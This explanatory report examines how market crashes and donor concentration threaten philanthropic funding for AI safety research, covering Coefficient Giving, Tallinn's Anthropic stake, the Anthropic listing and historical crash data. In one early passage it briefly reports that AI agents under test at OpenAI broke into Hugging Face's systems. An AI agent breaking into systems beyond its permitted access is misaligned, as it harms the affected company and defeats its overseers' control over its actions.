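# How market crashes and donor failures threaten the funding of AI safety research

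## Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is technical, policy and field-building work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. It includes experiments on whether a model will deceive the people who train it, the design of tests and audits, advice to governments, and courses that bring new researchers into the field. Little of this work has paying customers, so the people who do it depend on AI companies, governments or philanthropists for their salaries.

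AI safety research can lose its funding because of events unrelated to the quality of the work. Suppose a laboratory does good research on how to keep AI agents under control and depends on a grant from a foundation whose assets are shares. If the shares lose half their value, the foundation has less to give and may not renew the grant, even if the laboratory has just had its best year.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, to help analyse the breach. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Redwood had received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind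 of organisation would not exist without philanthropy. Drawing on the interview, the trade news site TNW argued in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. TNW inferred this from where the money comes from and offered no evidence on how funders behave after a loss.

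### Philanthropy, companies and governments

Philanthropic money is the easiest to count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for small grants, listed thirteen funders when it was last updated on 1 November 2026. Their entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

AI companies pay for their own safety teams, which work on unreleased models using company computers. The cost of these teams doesn't appear in lists of grants, because salaries and computing time are part of a general research budget. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also count as either safety work or product development. Companies' gifts to outsiders are more visible. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and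 security of AI agents. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has promised $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023 and now seems to be winding it down. Together these gifts are small compared with the philanthropic total, but they exclude the internal teams, which presumably cost the companies far more.

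Governments run safety institutes, notably in Britain and the United States, and finance some university research. AI Forge, a joint programme of two American science agencies, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. The British institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, part of it from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. These figures exclude the institutes' own running costs. Berger told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, which is one reason he thinks philanthropy should build up expertise before regulators need it.

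On these figures, philanthropy is probably the largest source of money for safety researchers who work outside the AI companies. Public announcements do not show whether it also exceeds what the companies spend internally. Financial shocks affect safety researchers differently depending on who funds them, because company teams rely on their employer's revenue and investors, government institutes on public budgets, and grantees on donors' wealth.

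### How a fortune becomes a grant

A donor's money passes through several intermediaries before it pays a researcher's salary, and the arrangement at each step helps determine who bears a loss.

A foundation is an organisation, usually exempt from most taxes, that makes grants with money from one or a few donors. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, employs the people who find and assess the grants. Many older foundations rely on an endowment, which is a pool of assets invested to fund grants over many years. A living donor can replenish an endowment after a crash, but can also stop giving. If the founder is dead, probably nobody will replenish it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds grants through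 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises the selection of recipients while donors supply the money for each round.

Some donors pledge money for AI safety research and pay it later. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026 to a new AI safety fund, payable over three to seven years. Many pledges are not legally binding. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets several donors finance the same projects, donors have two months to pay once they have fixed an amount. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the post that launched the platform, says that a donor who defaults is barred from taking part again and that the organisers try to find a replacement.

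A donor-advised fund offers more certainty. The donor gives money to an account at a charity and later recommends grants from it. The donor cannot take the money back, even after going broke. But the account normally stays invested, so its value can fall.

In regranting, a funder gives someone else a budget and lets them choose the recipients. At SFF, about 40 people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve fast grants. This involves more people in funding decisions but doesn't add new sources of money.

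### The main philanthropic funders

The table gives the amounts from Manifund for AI safety, with the main source of each funder's money.

| Funder | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors it advises |
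| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Seeks no outside donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Tallinn; from 2026 also Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
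| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants, including from Coefficient Giving |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donors on its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Seed money from its predecessor; donations |
| **Total** | **about $566m** | **about $1,852m** | |

Coefficient Giving's share of funding falls from 72 percent in 2025 (409 of 566) to 54 percent in 2026 (1,000 of 1,852). Its giving more than doubles, but other funders' giving grows faster from a low base, and the OpenAI Foundation enters the field.

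Both percentages are approximate. The $409 million combines Coefficient's $324 million AI fund with an $85 million fund for work on global catastrophic risks more generally, and some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI. But the public grants database also omits some AI grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million, more than the database shows for the whole AI fund. If $351 million is used instead of $409 million, the 2025 share is 69 percent.

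This objection is much weaker for 2026. In an earlier hiring notice, Coefficient Giving expected about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. By September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI alone, and it counted biosecurity separately, at over $150 million.

The other rows have faults too. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. This inflates the total and understates Coefficient's share. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. About 86 percent of SFF's money went to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum. The missing 2025 figure for Astralis overstates Coefficient's share. Astralis paid out more than $30 million in its first eighteen months,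 and if $30 million of that fell in 2025, Coefficient's share would drop from 72 to 69 percent.

Several of the forecasts for 2026 are guesses. Longview took down the hiring page that announced its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. If it gives $130 million rather than $250 million, Coefficient's share rises to 58 percent. Even so, Coefficient will probably supply more than half of the listed money in 2026, after supplying about two thirds or more in 2025.

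### Fewer donors than funds

A count of funds understates how concentrated the funding is, because the same people finance several of them. SFF is the clearest case. In 2025 Tallinn was its only funder, and the round came to $34.9 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). In 2026 the main round nearly doubled to $63.1 million. Tallinn paid $34.1 million of that, about as much as the year before, and the whole increase came from the $29 million paid by Moskovitz, whose household already finances most of Coefficient Giving.

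Both men also fund Lightcone Commons. For its first round, Habryka's post provisionally listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The round has since grown from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million, so their final contributions may be larger, but the site no longer lists each donor's amount.

On provisional figures, and counting Coefficient's $1 billion as Good Ventures money, Moskovitz and Tuna account for about $1,034 million of the 2026 total, or 56 percent. Tallinn adds $44 million, another 2 percent. Moskovitz and Tuna's other funding adds only two percentage points to Coefficient's 54 percent, but it matters more in practice than its size suggests. A laboratory with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons may think its funding is well diversified, even though all three funders draw on Moskovitz's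 money.

Under the rules of Lightcone Commons, one donor's exit would affect other donors as well as projects. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one is willing to go up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the rest alone. If one leaves before the round closes, as the rules allow, the other has to pay more or the project gets less.

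Some funders of AI safety research draw on several donors. Coefficient Giving relies less on a single donor than it once did. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Longview advises several donors, and Astralis says that no single donor dominates its pool. Having several donors spreads the risk that one person loses interest or falls out with a grantee, but it protects less well against a market crash if those donors own similar assets.

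Grantees know that relying on one funder is a problem. A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post by Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, asked why good organisations still had gaps in their budgets. Muehlhauser answered in part that they were trying to diversify their funding, and that money from funders other than Coefficient was scarcer.

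### Growth since 2022

AI safety funding reached its present scale very recently. The FTX Future Fund entered the field in 2022 and disappeared within the year, along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Open Philanthropy spent an estimated $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and was probably the world's largest funder of it, according to an older forum post repeated by Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. Such figures still circulate, but they are out of date and use narrower or different definitions from the table above.

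Coefficient Giving's own figures are more consistent. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Before Moskovitz joined, SFF's totals changed much less, from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Coefficient accounts for 46 percent of the increase of almost $1.3 billion between the two years in the table, and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for 19 percent.

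Some grants are paid over several years. Coefficient's recent awards include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Researchers will therefore receive less in 2026 than the total committed, and some of the rest will arrive in 2027 and 2028.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, can also change its plans within months. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in a letter that it might not increase its AI giving dramatically that year because it wanted to put long-term growth first. By September it expected to commit almost three times the 2025 amount. Berger's colleagues cited faster progress in AI and the prospect of new philanthropic money. Nothing in the structure of the field would prevent the funder from lowering its plans just as quickly.

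Money may not be the main constraint for now. Muehlhauser wrote in May that millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year because there are too few grantmakers. If so, a moderate fall in the donors' wealth might first reduce this unspent money, with little effect on grantees. The reader who had asked about budget gaps doubted the premise and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups could spend more usefully and still fall below Coefficient's funding bar, the expected benefit per dollar that a proposal must reach. A funder with less money would have reason to raise that bar.

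## What the donors' wealth consists of

How a market fall affects a grant budget depends on which assets the donor owns and how quickly the donor can sell them. Outsiders know only part of this. American private foundations file public tax returns that list their investments, but the returns appear late and leave out the founders' personal assets. For those, outsiders rely mostly on estimates by magazines and news agencies and on what the donors choose to disclose.

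### Moskovitz and Tuna

Dustin Moskovitz's fortune began with his shares in Facebook, now Meta. He also co-founded Asana, a much smaller listed company that sells work-management software. He and Cari Tuna have put part of their wealth into foundations, which cannot return it to them.

Nobody has published a full breakdown of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's wealth. In 2022, after Meta's share price collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, who then headed Open Philanthropy, wrote that the capital available to it had fallen over the past year. He added that public estimates understated what the couple could give, partly because they left out money already in foundations, and that Meta was a smaller part of the portfolio than some people assumed, though he didn't say how small. Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's estimate was fairly close but missed about $3 billion of foundation assets, and that the Forbes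 estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

Two well-known estimates of the same fortune therefore differed by a factor of two. Karnofsky's remark is also four years old, and the couple may have bought or sold a great deal since. Applying the fall in Meta's share price to their whole fortune probably overstates the loss, but nobody can say by how much without seeing the portfolio.

Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, he took part in its 2021 funding round through Open Philanthropy. An Associated Press report published by the broadcaster KSL says that, according to the couple's spokesperson, they transferred the stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit. Anthropic's share price has much effect on the couple's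 AI safety giving only if that nonprofit funds AI safety research.

Coefficient Giving has a clearer rule for new investments. It sometimes buys shares in for-profit companies whose work it considers useful for AI safety or biosecurity. According to Manifund, it announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in these companies and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient wants to fund AI policy work without a financial interest in the companies that the policies would affect. It expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

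The rule has a financial cost for AI safety research, because if the companies do well, the gains will pay for mosquito nets and won't increase Coefficient's budget for AI grants. If the companies fail, that budget loses only the money already spent on the shares. Coefficient's AI giving therefore still depends mainly on the couple's older wealth, and the composition of that wealth is the least certain part of this analysis.

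### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn's wealth has changed more than that of any other established donor. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, reports that the paper estimated his fortune at €474 million for its 2024 rich list, which ranked him eighth in Estonia. Two years later, Forbes estimated it at a little over $20 billion.

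Almost all of the increase comes from Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021 and invested again in 2022, about $60 million in all. Later investment diluted his share. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* cites a Forbes estimate that he still owns 1.15 percent, worth $15.6 billion at Anthropic's November 2026 public offering price of $83 a share. Tallinn hasn't confirmed the figure. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes that his exact stake is undisclosed and its value depends on dilution and whether he has sold any shares.

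Tallinn's estimated stake in Anthropic was worth $21 billion at the opening price of $111.50 on the first day of trading, out of a total fortune of $22.4 billion, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. Anthropic therefore made up about 94 percent of his wealth. The other $1.4 billion or so included his investments in more than a hundred start-ups and any cryptocurrency he held.

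Cryptocurrency used to matter more, and Tallinn once tied his giving to it. Under a five-year pledge that ended in 2024, he promised to fund grants each year worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Even a brief fall in the price could lower the minimum for the whole year. In his annual overviews on the forum LessWrong, Tallinn reported giving $44 million in 2023, when the pledge required about $24 million, and $51 million in 2024, when it required $42 million. The minimum rose by about three quarters between the two years but his giving rose by only 16 percent, so the price of ether did not determine what he gave. He has not published how much cryptocurrency he still holds.

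His giving for 2026, $44 million, is about 3 percent of the $1.4 billion he is thought to own outside Anthropic. If that estimate is roughly right, he could keep giving this much for many years without selling any Anthropic shares. A crash would be more likely to stop him from increasing his giving than to force him to cut it.

### Other cryptocurrency fortunes

Two more cryptocurrency fortunes have paid for work on AI risk, and neither is in the Manifund table. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy organisation and grantmaker that Tallinn co-founded. The gift was in Shiba Inu, a token that began as a joke and had risen enormously in price that spring. That valuation assumes that FLI could sell a very large holding without driving down the price. Later falls in cryptocurrency prices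 could not affect the part of the gift that FLI had already sold for dollars, so its present exposure depends on what it sold and how it invested the proceeds.

Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency companies Ripple and Stellar, endowed the Navigation Fund with about $1 billion. Its grants, which span several causes, grew from $4 million in its first year to more than $60 million by 2025. A fall in cryptocurrency prices now affects those grants only to the extent that the fund still holds any.

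The wealth behind several other funders is harder to trace. Longview and Astralis do not publish their donors' portfolios. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, which probably makes it less dependent on AI shares than funders that accept it, though its donors may still own technology shares. Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences made his fortune as chief executive of Google.

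### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 25.8 percent of OpenAI. Investors valued the company at roughly $850 billion in spring 2026, which made the stake worth about $220 billion, far more than any other fortune behind AI safety grants. The $250 million expected for AI safety in 2026 is about 0.11 percent of that.

If OpenAI lost 90 percent of its value, the foundation would still own assets worth about $22 billion, enough to pay for grants of this size for decades. In practice, two other things limit its giving. It has three priority programmes, and the one that includes AI safety, called AI resilience, also covers biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people. OpenAI is also not listed on a stock exchange, so the foundation cannot simply sell shares on the market to pay for grants.

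The stake also looks steadier than it is because it has no daily price. In November 2026, people could watch Anthropic's value fall but not OpenAI's, though OpenAI's prospects of raising money depended on the same investors. A Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times called Anthropic's weak first week unwelcome news for OpenAI, which hopes to list in 2027.

### The Anthropic money

Anthropic's listing created the largest potential source of new money for AI safety research. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the charitable promises into three groups.

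The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of Anthropic. It is a limited liability company owned by Anthropic, so it has more freedom than a conventional charity in how it gives. Anthropic has not published a timetable for payments or a full account of who will decide on them. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the share price rises 50 percent from a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the $83 offer price. From that baseline, the first addition would come at $124.50 a share and would be about 340 million shares, worth about $42 billion at that price.

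Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half the staff take part. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, at a share price of about $95. According to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of the TechCrunch article, Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. The match depends on employees keeping their pledges.

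The seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their shares. Anthropic's listing filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have yet to decide on dates and recipients. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). They have little reason to keep shares for control, because a founder can give away 98 percent of them and still help decide how the founders' controlling block of votes is cast. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy interviewed by the Associated Press, nevertheless thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

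TechCrunch's total of $156 billion combines the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match, but excludes the founders' pledges. At $95 a share, that is about 1.64 billion shares, so a $10 change in the share price changes the total by about $16 billion and the founders' pledges by $13.5 billion. The table applies this arithmetic to prices from Anthropic's first two weeks on the market.

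| Share price | When | Fund, employees and match | Founders' pledges | Tallinn's estimated stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 | Low on 25 November | $121bn | $100bn | $13.9bn |
| $83.00 | Offer price | $136bn | $112bn | $15.6bn |
| $87.64 | Close on 23 November | $144bn | $118bn | $16.5bn |
| $95.00 | TechCrunch's estimate, 19 November | $156bn | $128bn | $17.9bn |
| $122.18 | During trading on 3 December | $201bn | $165bn | $23.0bn |

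The first column of dollar totals rose by $80 billion in just over a week, without any new pledges. That is more than forty times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Such totals are a poor guide to next year's grants, because almost none of the holders can sell yet.

Most Anthropic shareholders are under a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell or transfer some of their shares. It lasts up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, but may end earlier once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, although some of their shares may be released after about 180. According to Ámbito, restrictions of up to a year also apply to certain holders of more than 0.5 percent, and Tallinn's estimated stake is more than twice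 that size.

So the share price in spring and later will matter more to grantees than the price in the first weeks. The end of a lock-up can push the price down, since many people become free to sell at the same time. Employees who give through donor-advised funds may then delay their grants further, because the law sets no deadline for granting the money.

### How much may reach AI safety research

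Only part of the Anthropic money is likely to go to AI safety research. The company has discussed using its Public Benefit Fund for large gifts to nonprofits and payments to "specific populations", with job losses from AI as one possible concern. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that none of the fund's money will go to lobbying or political donations, which rules out some work on AI policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the founders' pledge mainly as a response to the concentration of wealth. At least one founder plans to give to an American savings scheme for children.

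Anthropic's employees seem more likely to fund the field. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggested that the employees' money would probably go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. But effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are preparing for gifts from Anthropic's staff.

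Even a small share of the employees' pledges and the match would matter to AI safety research. If 5 percent went to the field in equal annual amounts over ten years, it would receive $380 million a year at $95 a share, about a fifth of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. At the November low of $73.85, it would receive $295 million a year. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and no survey of the donors supports any particular figure. Uncertainty about which causes the donors will choose affects the result far more than the November fall did, since a share of 1 percent instead of 5 would cut the amount by four fifths.

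Some funders are already acting on the expectation of new money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, to $1 billion. According to KSL's report, the decision reflected an expectation of considerably more future funding for such work. If the Anthropic donations turn out smaller or later than expected, plans that count on them will have to be funded from the older fortunes alone.

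### The selloff of autumn 2026

A grantee with three donors, one who owns Meta shares, one who owns Anthropic shares and one who owns ether, has three independent sources of money only if the three assets do not fall together. Since AI shares became so important to the field's donors, the first chance to observe whether these assets fall together came in the autumn of 2026.

Nvidia's share price fell 47.5 percent between its record on 6 October and 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Over the same weeks the Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, fell 17.9 percent, and the S&P 500, which covers large American companies in general, fell 11.6 percent. Moskovitz's holdings in Meta and Asana probably moved more like the Nasdaq than like Nvidia, though an index is a rough guide to any single share.

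Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left after a scandal over an affair, and on 20 November Reuters reported that American regulators were examining the company's accounts. These events partly explain why Nvidia fell further than the wider market. But other worries applied to the whole AI industry. Investors doubted that spending on AI could continue at its recent pace, credit had tightened, and voters in the midterm elections had backed limits on new data centres.

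Cryptocurrency also fell, with bitcoin dropping to about $55,659 on 21 November, its lowest level since September 2024, according to The National (2026). A $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in late October had already hurt bitcoin, and the fall in AI shares then spread to other risky assets. Gold, which many investors buy for safety, lost more than 4 percent on 20 November as traders expected higher interest rates. Mathieu Racheter of the Swiss bank Julius Baer said a shortage of available capital had made the falls worse. If he is right, assets with little else in common fell together because investors needed cash or faced higher borrowing costs. A foundation that had moved from technology shares into bitcoin or gold would still have lost money in those days.

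Anthropic's shares joined the decline as soon as they were listed. They peaked at $115.10 on the first day, closed at $97.17 and lost 8.5 percent on the second. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose roughly 6 percent after Nvidia reinstated Huang, but Anthropic's shares fell again. They closed below the offer price for the first time on 24 November, at $81.91, and fell to $73.85 the next day, 36 percent below their first-day peak.

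Anthropic's share price then recovered completely. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported a price of $122.18 on 3 December, 65 percent above the low. The wider market recovered only partly. cash.ch reported that the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, came close to its mid-November level that day, but by mid-November the selloff had already lasted more than a month.

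The market moves on 3 December also suggest that donors' assets do not always fall together. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on theoretical attacks against encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Rumours had spread that its models could break the encryption that protects digital currencies. *The AI Encryption Rumor Faded Fast. The Long-Term Bitcoin Risk Didn't* (2026), an investment column from finanzen.at, called the rumours overblown and noted that bitcoin was back above $60,000 on 1 December. Anthropic and seven other technology companies then backed official American advice to adopt new encryption standards as soon as possible. Bitcoin fell by about 11 percent towards $52,000, while Anthropic and the makers of security software rose, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. Meta lost about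 2 percent.

On that day, news about the power of AI raised the price of Anthropic's shares and apparently lowered the price of cryptocurrency, both of which donors hold. Anthropic's rise of about 8 percent added about $1.7 billion to Tallinn's estimated stake, almost as much as the whole field expects to receive in 2026. Traders may also have bought Anthropic because analysts expected it to join the Nasdaq 100, which would oblige index funds to buy its shares. One day's prices are weak evidence that the two assets will move in opposite directions in future, but they show that progress in AI can raise the value of AI shares while lowering that of cryptocurrency, even if both lose value when credit tightens.

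Grantees could not yet benefit from this difference. Tallinn's Anthropic shares gained value while a lock-up kept him from selling them. Donors can sell bitcoin and Meta shares at any time, but would have received less for them than before. Until spring 2027, the field's grants therefore depend largely on these older, more easily sold assets, and a rise in Anthropic's price can help only if donors spend other money in anticipation of selling their shares.

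It is still unclear how funders responded to the selloff. According to Manifund's list of 1 November, none of the largest funders had announced a cut because of the market. Coefficient was expanding its advisory service for other major philanthropists and had just appointed a new head for it. But Nvidia's 14 percent fall in one day and Anthropic's drop below its offer price came about three weeks later, so the list cannot show whether the worst of the selloff changed anyone's plans for 2027.

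## How much of that wealth a crash or catastrophe would destroy

A donor's loss depends on both the portfolio and the kind of shock. In a technology crash, AI and technology shares lose much of their value while the wider economy is largely unaffected. In a short general crash, almost all assets lose value at once and recover within months. A war, pandemic or other catastrophe can cause a depression, which is a fall in national output or consumption of 10 percent or more that usually lasts several years.

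The selloff of autumn 2026 was a small technology crash by historical standards. By 1 December the S&P 500 was back within 5.3 percent of its October record, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

### Technology crashes

The Nasdaq Composite fell by about 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, as investors sold the internet stocks they had bought in the late 1990s. It did not return to its old peak until April 2015. The index lost about 36 percent from November 2021 to December 2022, but had made up that loss by the end of February 2024.

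A single company can fall much further than an index. Meta's shares fell about 77 percent between September 2021 and November 2022, twice as much as the Nasdaq, then reached a new record in January 2024. Amazon lost more than 90 percent of its value after 2000 and later became one of the world's largest companies. Many other internet companies went bankrupt, and their shareholders gained nothing from the recovery. An index replaces failed companies with new ones, but a donor with most of their money in one company depends on that company surviving.

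Bitcoin lost about three quarters of its value between November 2021 and November 2022. A donor who had split their money between Meta and bitcoin would have done hardly better than one who held only one of them.

Neither technology crash caused a depression in the United States. *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions* (Barro and Ursúa, 2009) calculates that American shares lost 42 percent of their value after inflation from 2000 to 2002. Consumption and output per person barely changed. So donors can lose most of their wealth while the people around them keep their jobs. The 42 percent figure covers banks, oil companies and shops as well as technology companies, so a crash that begins in technology can spread to other industries.

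### The crash of 2020

When Covid-19 spread around the world, the S&P 500 fell by 34 percent from 19 February to 23 March 2020. It was back at a record by 18 August. The Nasdaq recovered faster, reaching a record in June, because people who had to stay at home spent more time and money online. Bitcoin lost about half its value in March and finished the year at roughly four times its January price.

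The pandemic killed millions of people, most of them after share prices had recovered. Prices recovered partly because central banks cut interest rates and bought huge quantities of bonds, and because governments replaced much of the income that households and firms had lost. Power stations, data centres and payment systems also kept working. A donor who valued their assets in March 2020 would have planned for a far smaller budget than one who waited until December.

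This was a lucky outcome, and a pandemic can do far more economic damage. Barro and Ursúa think the 1918–20 influenza probably caused the American depression of 1917–21, in which consumption fell by 16 percent. American shares lost 47 percent in real terms from 1916 to 1920.

### What shares have lost in depressions

The best evidence on depressions comes from long runs of data on many countries. Barro and Ursúa cover 30 countries and 3,037 country-years, ending in 2006. They define a stock market crash as a real loss of at least 25 percent over one or more years, and use the 10 percent threshold for depressions, measured per person. They find 232 crashes and 100 depressions. In 71 cases, a crash and a depression occurred in overlapping or adjacent years.

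Only 31 percent of the crashes came with a depression, but 71 percent of the depressions came with a crash. Of the 25 major depressions, in which consumption or output fell by at least a quarter, 23 came with a crash. The pattern does not depend much on which countries are in the sample. In an earlier version with 25 countries, Barro and Ursúa found that 30 percent of crashes came with a depression.

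In the 71 joint cases, shares lost 53 percent on average over 3.8 years. The average for crashes without a depression was 43 percent over 2.9 years. The difference is smaller than one might expect, and a donor who looked only at the average share price might conclude that a depression is not much worse than an ordinary crash. But the averages conceal some losses that were close to total:

| Country | Period | Real loss on shares |
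|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1943–47 | 97% |
| Portugal | 1974–78 | 97% |
| Germany | 1914–20 | 91% |
| Germany | 1944–48 | 91% |
| Italy | 1944–45 | 89% |
| Peru | 1981–82 | 86% |
| United States | 1929–31 | 55% |

War accounts for much of the difference between bad cases and terrible ones. Of the 25 major depressions, 19 struck countries at war. Crashes were also deeper in wartime, when 19 of 40 wiped out at least half the value of shares, compared with 60 of 192 in peacetime. A depression accompanied 73 percent of wartime crashes and 22 percent of peacetime ones. The peacetime figure rose to 46 percent when there was also a banking or currency crisis and more than half of the countries in the sample were in trouble.

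Investors in neutral countries also lost heavily around the First World War. Swiss shares lost 68 percent between 1914 and 1920, and Swedish shares lost 60 percent in 1917–18. A war elsewhere could similarly do great damage to the portfolios of donors whose wealth is in American companies, even if the United States were not attacked.

A richer donor might hope to sit out the bad years in something safer than shares. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, compared shares with government bills, which are short-term loans to the state. He looked at 35 countries and found 60 occasions in the twentieth century on which output per person fell by 15 percent or more. The average fall was 29 percent. For a given country, the chance of entering such a slump was about 1.7 percent a year. These are his average real returns per year, each from between three and nine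 countries:

| Crisis | Shares | Government bills |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | −15.3% | +7.5% |
| Depressions after the Second World War | −27.8% | +6.7% |
| First World War | −16.0% | −9.0% |
| Second World War | −13.5% | −18.0% |

In peacetime depressions, government bills gained value while shares collapsed. During the world wars, bills lost value too, and in the second they did worse than shares. This was mainly because of inflation. Governments seldom refused outright to pay their debts, but they repaid them in money that bought much less. A donor who holds government bills to prepare for another Great Depression would be badly prepared for a world war. Barro suggests that gold and diamonds, and maybe Swiss bank accounts, do better in wartime.

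There is less evidence on how long the damage lasts. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* estimates, from more than a century of data on 24 countries, that economies later regain roughly half of the consumption they lose in a disaster. Share prices may recover more or less than consumption does, but the estimate gives donors little reason to expect the quick return to normal that followed the 2020 crash.

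### Where the historical record falls short

Barro and Ursúa's sample includes only countries with annual data on share returns going back to at least the early 1930s. This favours countries whose markets survived. Russia, where shareholders lost everything after the 1917 revolution, isn't in the sample. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa, 2011) extended the economic data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output, but data on output don't measure what shareholders lost where no market remained.

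Even within the sample, information on shares is scarcest where the economy did worst. Barro has full data on asset returns for only 21 of his 60 slumps. Output fell by 45 percent or more in ten of the 60, and he has returns for three of those: France, Italy and Japan in the Second World War. Barro and Ursúa later filled some of the gaps. Their table shows a loss of 37 percent on Greek shares for 1939–40, but the data then break off until 1952. Greek consumption or output fell by 66 percent between 1939 and 1942, so the true loss on shares was probably much greater.

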